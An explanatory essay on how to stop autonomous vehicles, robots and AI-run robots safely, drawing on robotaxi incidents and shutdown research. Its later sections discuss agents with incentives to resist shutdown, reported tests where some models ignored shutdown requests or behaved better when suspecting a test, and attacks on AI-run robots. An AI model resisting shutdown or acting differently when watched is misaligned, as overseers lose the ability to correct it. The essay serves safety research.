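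Microsoft's robot safety guidance requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop, each of which must stop all motion. This works well for an arm bolted to the floor, but a robot balancing on two legs can't meet the requirement just by cutting its power, because it would keep moving until it hit the ground.

### The rule for cars in trouble

When a driverless car can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", which the engineering society SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. In a car with a driver, the driver can do this. At the higher levels of automation, the car takes over this responsibility, as the engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) points out. It therefore has to recognise the problem and choose where to stop.

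"Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which can still be considerable. A car whose cameras have failed may only be able to brake in its lane. One that has only lost its data link can usually still sense the road, so it could pull over or drive to a depot. Both are better for traffic than stopping in the lane, but they require the car to keep moving with a fault that it may have misidentified.

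### The car that pulled over with a woman underneath

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. He reports that a car with a human driver hit the woman first, at about 35 km/h, and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi then hit her at about 30 km/h, braked hard and stopped.

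The stop would have been reasonably good if the taxi had stayed there. But about 0.05 seconds later it began to pull out of the traffic lane with the woman underneath. It reached 12 km/h and dragged her 20 feet (6 m) before its wheels slipped so much that the software detected a failure and stopped the taxi. A rear wheel came to rest on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

The software had lost track of the pedestrian during the first collision, and it didn't recognise her legs, although part of them was visible to a side camera throughout. It then classified the impact as one from the side, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact. The consultants who analysed the crash for Cruise also found that the car had miscalculated its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

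The car requested advice from Cruise's remote centre in Arizona but didn't wait for an answer. Koopman notes that the dragging was well under way before anyone there could have intervened. Rescuers had to ask the centre to immobilise the car so they could free the woman. A stopped car is safe for people working under it only if they know it will stay stopped.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), a longer analysis of the case, reports that the investigation portrayed the dragging as part of a safety measure, the car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. It is less clear why Cruise chose an immediate pull-over. San Francisco had complained for months about driverless taxis blocking roads, and Koopman suggests Cruise may have been responding to this. He considers it unwise, given the state of the technology, to let a car move itself after a crash that injured someone.

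That advice seems right for a collision with a pedestrian. Waiting for a person to look at the video would have delayed traffic for a few minutes, while moving risked what actually happened. The same advice could do harm if the car had stopped on a railway crossing.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials the day after the crash. Cruise showed or tried to show the full video in those briefings but didn't point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

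### Waiting for an answer in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though a car sometimes first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation came faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at the junctions.

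Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on after more than 96% of these stops, but staff or emergency workers had to move them manually after the rest. Requests began to far exceed the usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

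The count of 1,593 stops overstates the problem in one way, because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or already parked out of the way. It also doesn't show how long each stop lasted. A page from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which probably confuses the number of stops with the number of cars. The page also mentions at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage.

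The city's own count is much lower but measures harm more directly. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven incidents, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency thinks its count is too low because staff were busy with the emergency, and it finds the effects of the cars hard to separate from those of the blackout.

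Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but left the cars on the street. Waymo directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

### Why the help ran out

A remote centre can seem to have plenty of staff on an ordinary day and still fail in a blackout. Suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 people answering their requests for help, and each answer takes one minute. Normally each car asks for help once every 200 minutes of driving, so only about four of the 20 people are busy at any moment.

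In a blackout, each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can release 20 cars a minute, which is enough to keep 200 cars driving, since 200 / 10 = 20. The other 600 stand still, and each stop lasts

600 / 20 = 30 minutes

The company would need about 73 people to keep up. These numbers are invented, and Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car. But the example shows how most of a fleet can stop even though every car works as designed.

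Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the company's performance and argued that giving the vehicles more power to act could have resolved the jams, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. This is probably the right direction for dark traffic lights, which the cars handled well thousands of times that day. But it also leaves fewer human checks to catch a car's mistake at a busy junction, and the lack of a human check was the problem in the Cruise case.

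### A hundred cars in Wuhan

The clearest fleet-wide stoppage of 2026 happened in Wuhan, in central China, on 31 March. At 8:57 p.m., police began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure and said nobody was hurt. A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters (2026).

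Stopping in the lane was a poor safe state for some of these cars. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* notes that videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting them from behind. According to a July commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, cars stopped on major ring roads, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until police helped. That stop was dangerous because the passenger had nowhere safe to walk, whereas it was a nuisance for another passenger, who could open the door and walk away, according to an account in FintecDaily.

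The cause is still uncertain. According to ifeng, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were as their minimal-risk response. Consistent with that account, a customer service worker told the passenger who walked away that it was a network fault. But the police cited only a system failure, and by early September Baidu had not published a cause or described its repairs.

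China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months after the incident and resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). In August, users in Wuhan found they could order Apollo Go cars again in some outer districts. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require a car's onboard system to handle an unstable link or a loss of remote help. If ifeng is right about the cause, this requirement addresses it directly, since a car whose sensors still work shouldn't have to stop on a ring road when a server is down.

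### What many stopped cars do to a city

An ambulance can usually get around one stalled car, by taking another street if necessary. Suppose stalled cars block 1% of streets, and blockages are independent. The ambulance's street and its alternative are then both blocked 0.01% of the time. If ten times as many cars stall and block 10% of streets, both are blocked 1% of the time, a hundred times as often. The real figure may be higher, because stalled cars tend to collect at the same busy junctions.

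Driverless cars can also trap each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for remote workers who deal with each car separately.

The people who could clear the cars are needed elsewhere too. During the blackout, San Francisco's emergency line took about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. Dispatchers still had to make 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes.

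An earthquake would be a much harder test, since it could cut power, phone networks and roads at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis blocking rescue crews. Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they didn't now require some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

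San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, along with joint exercises to test them. In reply to the commission's questions, Waymo said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed addressing in that proceeding. The city has the better argument, because the harm in San Francisco and Wuhan came from many cars stopping at once. A company can test one car's emergency stop on a closed road, but that wouldn't reveal what happens when many cars stop together.

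### Robots that fall over

A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, much as a person does. If its power goes off, it falls. A rigid rod of length L that tips over from upright, pivoting at its foot, hits the ground with its top end moving at

speed = √(3 × g × L)

If a robot 1.75 m tall topples like a rigid rod, its head hits the ground at about 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. If it weighs 70 kg, evenly distributed, the fall releases about 600 joules, more than seven times the 80-joule threshold that aviation authorities have used for drones. A real robot folds at the knees, and a person it hits wouldn't absorb all the energy. Even so, someone who presses an emergency stop because the robot is standing too close could make it fall on them. From a lean of five degrees, the rod takes about a second and a quarter to fall, which leaves little time for someone looking the other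 way to move.

The category 0 stop that suits a welding arm is therefore a bad default for a walking robot. In a category 2 stop, the robot stands still and keeps balancing, but it stays powered and could fall later. The best option is usually a form of category 1 stop, in which the robot lowers itself to a stable position before switching off.

In September 2026, Agility Robotics, an American company whose robots are used by Amazon and Toyota, unveiled a humanoid robot called the Digit 5. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, it monitors its surroundings for people and avoids them, stops or sits down. In the company's promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected".

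Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, so it has less far to fall, and a robot that can rest on its knees without power is in a state similar to a landed drone's. But kneeling takes time and requires working motors. Suppose it takes two seconds and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The person covers 3.2 m in that time, so a robot 1.75 m tall has to detect them about 5 m away to finish kneeling before they are close enough for it to fall on them. At a blind corner in a warehouse, it may not be able to detect them that early. Kneeling also won't help if the battery or the controller fails suddenly. A promotional video of the robot kneeling doesn't show how often it can do so in time.

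Safety standards haven't caught up with walking robots. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was updated in 2025, but Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, an article by a supplier, says the standard was written primarily for stationary arms. The article argues that walking robots should slow down, change route or pause in proportion to the danger instead of defaulting to a full emergency stop. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in warehouses, and Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* points out that robots that balance on legs raise new problems. In 2025 an ISO committee was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

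In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies. Most dealt with physical safety, including how to handle falls, and fewer dealt with standards.

Satyress, a Californian company, explains on its website how people can physically stop ThreeHalves, its rescue robot with a humanlike upper body on four legs. ChinaTechNews' *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), a repost of a Newsweek report, says that brakes and locking pins are meant to immobilise the robot if its systems fail, and that piercing its air reservoirs also stops it. The company adds that an ordinary doorway would slow the robot considerably.

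A four-legged robot is much easier to stop safely, because it can stand with its joints locked. Some people online suspect that Satyress's robot is an art project, and Satyress isn't developing it as an autonomous machine. Publishing instructions for stopping a robot is still a good idea, since the person who needs them may be a firefighter who has never seen one before. Publishing them wouldn't suit a machine that criminals want to disable, such as a security robot.

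### An exit for each phase, or one button

In *Physical AI Safety* (November 2026), Abhinandan Gill-Lakhowal makes a related argument about industrial robots with some autonomy: a physical action can't always be broken off cleanly, and stopping halfway can create new dangers. For example, a robot pouring molten metal can simply stop before the ladle tips. Halfway through the pour, freezing in place could be the worst choice, and it may be safer to finish or tip the ladle back.

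Gill-Lakhowal therefore wants engineers to approve in advance how a robot should leave each stage of a task if it loses permission to continue. Factories already have some of these exits. PackML and ISA-88, two widely used schemes for organising automated production, define states such as holding and aborting, and many valves move to a set position when they lose power. Engineers would have to check whether these cover every stage. Losing permission also differs from a fault, because the robot may be working properly and safely when it happens.

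The case for one simple button is that people in an emergency can't be expected to know which stage of its task a robot has reached. In 1981 a robot arm crushed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese factory, after he climbed over its safety fence instead of opening it, which would have cut the power. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that his colleagues didn't know how to switch the robot off and couldn't help him until someone managed to.

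An exit plan can let the robot choose the exit when someone presses the button, so people don't have to. This works only if the robot's software identifies the situation correctly. The Cruise car had different responses for different kinds of collision, and it chose the wrong one because its software had misclassified the impact. A simpler rule, to stay put after any collision, would have prevented the car from dragging the pedestrian.

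The right way to stop a robot depends mostly on the reason for stopping it. If a supervisor withdraws permission and nobody is in danger, the robot has time for a planned exit, and if it misjudges which stage of its task it has reached, the mistake will usually only spoil some goods. If a person is trapped, the stop should depend on as little software as possible. A factory can provide a planned exit for ordinary withdrawals of permission and an independent red button that overrides it, including when the planned exit stalls. A walking robot or a ladle of molten metal may still need a short controlled movement before the red button cuts the power, and engineers should keep that movement the same every time if they can.

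Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. Random timing is good at finding cases that engineers overlooked, but it mostly tests the long stages. If the dangerous part of a pour takes up 1% of the cycle, 299 random withdrawals will hit it about three times on average, with a 5% chance of missing it completely. Testers should also aim some withdrawals at the shortest and most dangerous stages.

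## Stopping a robot run by an AI model

Planned exits work best when engineers know in advance what a robot might be doing when someone stops it. They can know this about a robot that pours the same metal all day. This is harder to predict for an embodied AI agent, a robot or vehicle in which an AI model chooses the actions, because the model may put together a new sequence of actions for each request. But people can tell such a robot to stop, which they can't do with a welding arm, though this is less dependable than cutting the power.

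### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to clear the table. Cameras and other sensors supply data to an AI model, usually a large one trained on text, images or both. The model estimates what is on the table and picks a next step, such as moving a glass to the sink. Motion software turns that step into a path for the arm and a target for each joint. Motor controllers adjust the current so that the joints follow the path. The cameras record the result, and the loop starts again. A battery powers all of these parts.

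*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on protecting these robots from attackers, describes two main ways an AI model can run a robot. In some robots, a language model writes a plan and separate software carries it out using a library of skills. In others, a single model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The difference matters for stopping a robot because only the first kind produces a written plan that a person or a program can check before anything moves.

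The model may also run on a company's servers instead of on the robot. In that case, disconnecting the robot's battery leaves the model running. If the model is shut down instead, the motors still have power and may keep their last instruction, much as the Airspeeder kept its last throttle setting.

A stop can act at any of these layers:

| Where the stop acts | What it can catch | What it can miss |
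|---|---|---|
| The model, through a spoken or typed order | Any problem that a person notices and can describe | Cases where the model misreads the order, doesn't comply or has crashed |
| A check on the plan | A forbidden step, before the robot moves | Dangers that don't appear in the plan, or that come from a wrong picture of the room |
| The motion software | Too much speed or force, or a person in the way | A smooth, gentle movement that does harm, such as pouring bleach into a kettle |
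| Motor power | Any movement that the motors are driving, whatever the software is doing | A fall, a dropped load, or a pan that the robot has left on the heat |

A stop that acts close to the motors depends on less software, but it also uses less information about what the robot is doing. Cutting the power works even when the robot's model has gone badly wrong, but a robot arm holding a glass can't put it down first. Ordering the model to stop might let the arm put the glass down first, but only if the model is working properly, and people often want to stop a robot because its model isn't.

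Cutting the power also doesn't remove the cause of a dangerous action. If something in the model's stored memory led it to choose that action, it may choose the same action after a restart. Liu and colleagues warn that a monitor that blocks dangerous movements can miss false information in the memory, and that this information may then affect many later tasks.

### A robot with a reason to accept the switch

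A robot can't finish its task if it is off. A program that only maximises its chance of success therefore has a reason to keep anyone from switching it off, even if nobody designed it to protect itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would instead have a reason to leave its off switch working.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a game between a robot and a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

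Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth, on average:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a person who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. It beats acting at once by 4, the loss that the person prevents (0.4 × 10).

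This works only because the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. If, say, a faulty fuse switched the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

The robot must also be uncertain whether the action is good. If it put the probability at 0.99, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9, so it would have little reason to defer. A robot that is completely certain expects to gain nothing by deferring, even if it is wrong.

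The person has to judge well too. Suppose the person makes the right choice with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4

which beats acting at once only if q is above 0.6. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer if the person is more likely to be right than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is 95% sure would therefore defer only to someone who is right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

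Their calculations for people who make mistakes assumed particular statistical patterns for the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called those assumptions typically unrealistic, solved the game for any pattern, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain, but the robot would be less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. This is a bigger problem for a household robot than for a machine with two or three possible actions.

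Finally, the game assumes that the switch works. Suppose it works with probability s when the person presses it. Deferring is then worth

6 − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − s) = 2 + 4s

This is 6 with a switch that always works, 4 with one that works half the time, and 2 with one that never works, the same as with a robot that never asks. The robot is equally willing to be shut down in all three cases. *Human Control* (2023) also treats a system's decision to obey and the shutdown itself as separate events in its mathematics.

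Making an AI model willing to stop does not fix a switch that fails, as the Airspeeder's did. Several of the drone cases show how easily people can wrongly believe they have a working switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their game, in which the robot makes one decision and can learn what the person wants only from the switch. A real robot works for hours and has other sources of information, so it may have less reason to leave the decision to the person.

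### Why willing shutdown is hard to secure

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes three things a designer would want from a capable AI agent. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, it shouldn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and it should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The difficulty is in meeting all three, since a machine that does nothing until someone switches it off meets the first two.

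Thornley proves that it is hard to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone, even under conditions that look harmless, such as the agent having consistent preferences and thinking one step ahead. "Preference" here is shorthand for how the agent acts. An agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, so it leaves the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

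But a useful agent has many preferences. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run. That makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent can compare the two runs in every pair and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length of run and so has a reason to interfere with the button. Adjusting the agent until it is indifferent between two runs doesn't solve the problem, because one extra fact in either run would make it prefer that run.

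The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent its own shutdown. An agent that would rather find 101 facts at the next step than 50 now would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. But people generally want patient robots, since most useful jobs involve effort now for a result later.

Engineers could train the agent not to interfere with its shutdown button, but Thornley thinks this can be only part of the answer. They can train only against the kinds of interference they think of, and the agent may learn to avoid those examples without learning the general rule. Its aversion to interfering may also be strong enough in training but too weak when it has more to gain. Nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to check for these problems.

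Recent tests, including those in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), find that some AI models do not always comply with a request to shut down. These tests may not show how the models behave in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a model often considered that it might be under test, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

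Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theory proves less than it seems to. Thornley's proof describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and the request can change that preference, just as a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting may drop it when its owner says so. People who ask a robot to stop usually have a reason, so a robot that gives any weight to what people want should reconsider its action. In the earlier example, if the request lowers the probability that the action is good from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected value of acting falls from +2 to −4, and switching off becomes the better choice.

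Thorstad is mainly answering the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe. People could make their reasons for stopping very clear in that case, but the reasons are often less clear in a workshop. Someone whose hand is trapped behind a shelf may only manage to shout "stop", and the robot's cameras may show nothing wrong. The robot will then stop only if its model gives a bare request enough weight compared with the task. Thorstad is right that a capable agent need not resist shutdown, but designers still have to make sure the model gives such requests enough weight, and Thornley's doubts about training apply to that too.

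In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) also proposes getting round the theorems by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well however long it runs, but it wouldn't give up anything to change when it shuts down. Thornley and others found that the training method worked well in tests on simple simulated agents.

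Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes an agent perform worse. In a small grid game, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. An ordinary agent learns to press it when this yields more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, however many coins the long game offers. How much worse a real robot would perform would depend on how often its job requires it to keep itself running, which a coin game can't measure.

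### What researchers have tried on real robots

The survey by Liu and colleagues covers work up to 15 August 2026 and lists 61 defences for AI-run robots. Researchers tested a little over half of them only in simulation, and about two in five at least partly on a robot or with physical objects. A few are hard to classify.

Several methods of checking a plan have been tested on real robots. Safety Chip compares the steps a language model proposes with formal safety rules and removes any that break them. RoboGuard and SafeGate also check plans against rules. AHA and REFLECT, which use AI models to recognise that a task has gone wrong, have been tested on robots too. The survey gives the number of physical trials for only one defence, VLAGuard, which makes a model harder to distract with misleading images and was tested in 2,000 trials.

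Some of the ideas tested only in simulation matter a good deal for stopping. PROTEA has a separate AI model judge each plan before the robot carries it out. RoVer monitors a model's choices while the robot works, and VLSA adds a layer of safety limits to the model's movements. Ask Before You Act calls in a person when the model is uncertain, much as the robot does in the off-switch game. Simulation is a reasonable first step, but the results are weak evidence of how a stop would work on a real robot. Liu and colleagues point out that simulators often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and the behaviour of safety stops.

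Of the 18 defences closest to the motors, which protect how the robot carries out movements, ten had some test on a robot or with physical objects, compared with just over a third of the other defences. But most of those ten detect or correct mistakes, and a robot may still need a separate stop when the correction fails.

A defence can also stop a robot too often. A defence that refused every action would block every attack but be useless, so Liu and colleagues want researchers to report needless stops, delays and lost work as well as the attacks prevented. Large AI models may also be too slow to check every small movement, in which case simpler software would have to make the fastest decisions.

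Six of the 58 attacks in the survey target the networks and message-passing software that connect a robot's parts, but only two of the 61 defences cover them. An order from a remote operator usually has to travel through that software, so there is little research to show that remote stops are safe. The low count doesn't show that they are unsafe, because, according to the survey, the number of papers on a topic measures academic attention rather than danger.

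### What carries over about the switch and its link

The most important lesson from the Airspeeder is that a stop shouldn't depend on the controller it is supposed to override. This applies fully to AI-run robots, though their controller is much larger. A stop button that only sends a message to the AI model depends on that model. A second AI model that checks the first is not fully independent either. Liu and colleagues warn that the two may share a weakness if they come from the same family or rely on the same wrong information about the room.

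The effect can be large. Suppose a model chooses a dangerous action in one task out of 1,000, and a separate checker misses 5% of those actions. If the errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through in one task out of 20,000. But if half of the dangerous actions come from a mistaken picture of the room that the checker shares, so that it misses all of those, the figure is

0.001 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.000525

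or about one task in 1,900. (These numbers are invented.)

An AI controller also adds a problem that the Airspeeder didn't have. If Thornley is right, a capable agent may have a goal that a working switch would frustrate, unlike a faulty radio receiver, which may disable a switch but has no goals. Engineers already check whether a single fault could disable both the controller and the switch. With an AI controller, they also have to consider whether anything the controller can do would affect the switch.

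Stopping when a signal disappears only partly applies to robots run by AI models, because a robot with a remote model has at least two links to lose, one to its operator and one to the model. Without the link to the model, the robot can't choose its next action, so simpler software on board has to bring it to a safe state. The robotaxis in Wuhan may have failed in a similar way, if they stopped because they lost contact with their servers. A robot with its model on board can keep operating without either link, as a hardened drone can.

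Losing the link also raises the question of what a robot should do if it has asked for permission and gets no answer. In the off-switch example, going ahead is worth 2 on average and stopping is worth 0, so it seems better to treat silence as permission. But if the bad outcome were −100 instead of −10, going ahead would be worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34

and stopping would be far better. The right response to silence therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Engineers can fix that response beforehand for a known task. If they leave it to the model, the safety of a lost link depends on the model's estimate of the danger. And none of this helps when the link is fine and the model is choosing badly.

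A monitored link is still useful, but the operator can infer less from it when an AI model runs the robot. The operator needs to know that the order arrived, that the model has stopped choosing actions and that the motors have stopped. The model may also have started other programs, and *Human Control* counts a system as shut down only when any such subagents have shut down too.

The model's report that it has stopped is weak evidence, because the operator has reason to doubt the model. A sensor measuring the current in the motors gives much better evidence that the arm has stopped moving, but it can't show whether a program is still running on a remote server.

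### What carries over about tests, safe states and misuse

The same calculation applies to the parts that cut a robot's power. A relay that opens in all of 299 realistic trials supports a claim of 99% reliability, whether an AI model or a person was steering the robot. The same number of trials provides much weaker evidence about a spoken order to the model, because the formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, and a model's response can vary with the wording, the task and what happened earlier in the conversation. Testing "stop" 299 times while a robot folds towels provides little evidence of what it will do when a child says "wait, no" while it is carrying a pan.

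An update to the model can also change its behaviour, so earlier trials may no longer apply. Changing the model doesn't affect a relay that is independent of it. A model might also behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a relay can't.

Liu and colleagues recommend testing in three stages: in simulators, then with realistic sensor conditions, and then on a complete robot. For dangerous physical tests, they call for safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop. The stop has to be reliable before these tests begin, so engineers have to check it separately.

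The need for a safe state in each task carries over, and it becomes harder to meet. A drone has a short list of fail-safe responses, but a household robot that accepts any request in ordinary language doesn't even have a complete list of tasks. Suppose it has 20 skills, such as gripping, pouring and opening a door, and each task uses five of them in a row. That allows

20⁵ = 3,200,000

different sequences. Engineers can study how to stop each of the 20 skills, but a safe way to stop one skill may be unsafe after another. It is usually harmless to stop with an open gripper, for example, but not if the robot has just lifted a knife above someone's foot.

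The model could work out for itself how to stop safely, and it might do this better than a fixed rule when the task is unfamiliar. But the stop would then depend on the model's understanding of the situation, and an error in that understanding may be the reason for stopping the robot. For the same reason, it is still hard to choose between an immediate power cut and a controlled stop.

As with drones, a robot's stop command also needs protection against misuse, because anyone who can trigger it can disable the robot. The survey includes attacks that make AI-run robots freeze or repeatedly refuse to work. A drone owner can protect a stop command by securing the radio link, but that isn't enough for a robot run by an AI model, because the model also takes in words from signs, documents and other people, and has to distinguish real orders from sentences that only look like orders.

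Biyani and colleagues tested whether AI agents obey unauthorized stop requests, though the agents were doing software work, not controlling robots. Each of seven models received 32 such requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of them, Anthropic's Fable 5 for one and the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B for none. Models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey unauthorized ones most often, though DeepSeek V4 Pro was fairly good at obeying genuine requests and ignoring unauthorized ones. Thirty-two requests are enough to show that Gemini and Fable differ, but too few to rank models with similar scores.

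When the researchers gave the models a way to verify who had sent a request, most of them obeyed genuine requests more often. A similar check makes sense for remote orders to a robot. Requiring one before the red stop button works would be dangerous, because someone whose sleeve is caught in the robot's arm has no time to prove who they are.

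## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

Checking who sent a stop order only helps if somebody has already settled who may give one. In the United States, until recently, hardly anyone except the operator could lawfully stop a drone in flight, because federal criminal laws cover most of the usual methods. *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, explains that intercepting a drone's signals to find its pilot can break the wiretapping laws, and that jamming or spoofing a drone can break laws that protect communications and satellites. It also says that taking over a drone can break the main computer-hacking law, and that shooting one down can count as destroying an aircraft.

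### Who has an exemption in the United States

Only four federal departments had an exemption from these laws until 18 December 2025, when President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law. The act offers an exemption to state, local, tribal and territorial police forces and prison services. The White House's World Cup task force announced the change in *Protecting America's Airspace* (2025). The new power lapses at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews it, according to an order from the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator.

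Congress changed the law before the World Cup began on 11 June 2026, but local forces could not use the new power until a rule took effect on 1 July. For nearly three weeks, local officers probably had to work under federal authority, as deputies on FBI task forces. By 20 June officials had recorded more than 600 drone incursions at the American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). By 1 July the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, with priority for the host cities.

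Under the Department of Homeland Security's rule, *6 CFR Part 124*, an officer who stops a drone must have passed an FBI course and hold a drone pilot's certificate. Contractors may not stop drones. The agency normally has to give 30 days' notice of an operation and coordinate with the FAA. The officer must judge that this particular drone poses a threat now. A history of drones at the site can support that judgement but isn't enough on its own. Officers must use the least disruptive method that would work, and they may not stop a drone if doing so would endanger the public more than the drone does.

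A superior can order the officer not to make a stop, but can't order one if the officer has concluded that the conditions aren't met. Because either can block a stop, wrongful stops are rarer and missed threats more common.

When a drone puts lives at immediate risk and there is no time to coordinate, a trained officer may act first, but the agency must notify the federal authorities within two hours. An officer trained only in detection may not act even in such an emergency.

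Officers must also make reasonable efforts to confirm that the target isn't a known, authorized aircraft. A check like this might have saved the Customs and Border Protection drone that the military shot down in Texas, but the rule doesn't apply to federal agencies.

### Airports and the fight over jamming

Airport operators still can't stop a drone themselves. Before the July rule, the FAA's *UAS Detection, Mitigation, and Response on Airports* supported countermeasures only when the four federal departments used them. Justice and Homeland Security could use countermeasures at an airport in an emergency. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024), from Congress's audit office, recommended changing the law, and the office now considers that done. But the new power belongs to police officers, so an airport needs its own trained police force or help from one nearby.

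AAAE (2026), an association of airport executives, asked the government to train more officers and to explain how it checks that approved equipment won't disrupt airports. The association also asked the government to confirm that airport staff who aren't police may keep using the detection equipment they already have.

The rule includes a check on whether relying on the police works. Police forces must report how many requests for protection they received from airports and other critical sites, and how many they couldn't meet. If the police can't fully protect these sites, the FBI must recommend how to extend the power to the sites' owners.

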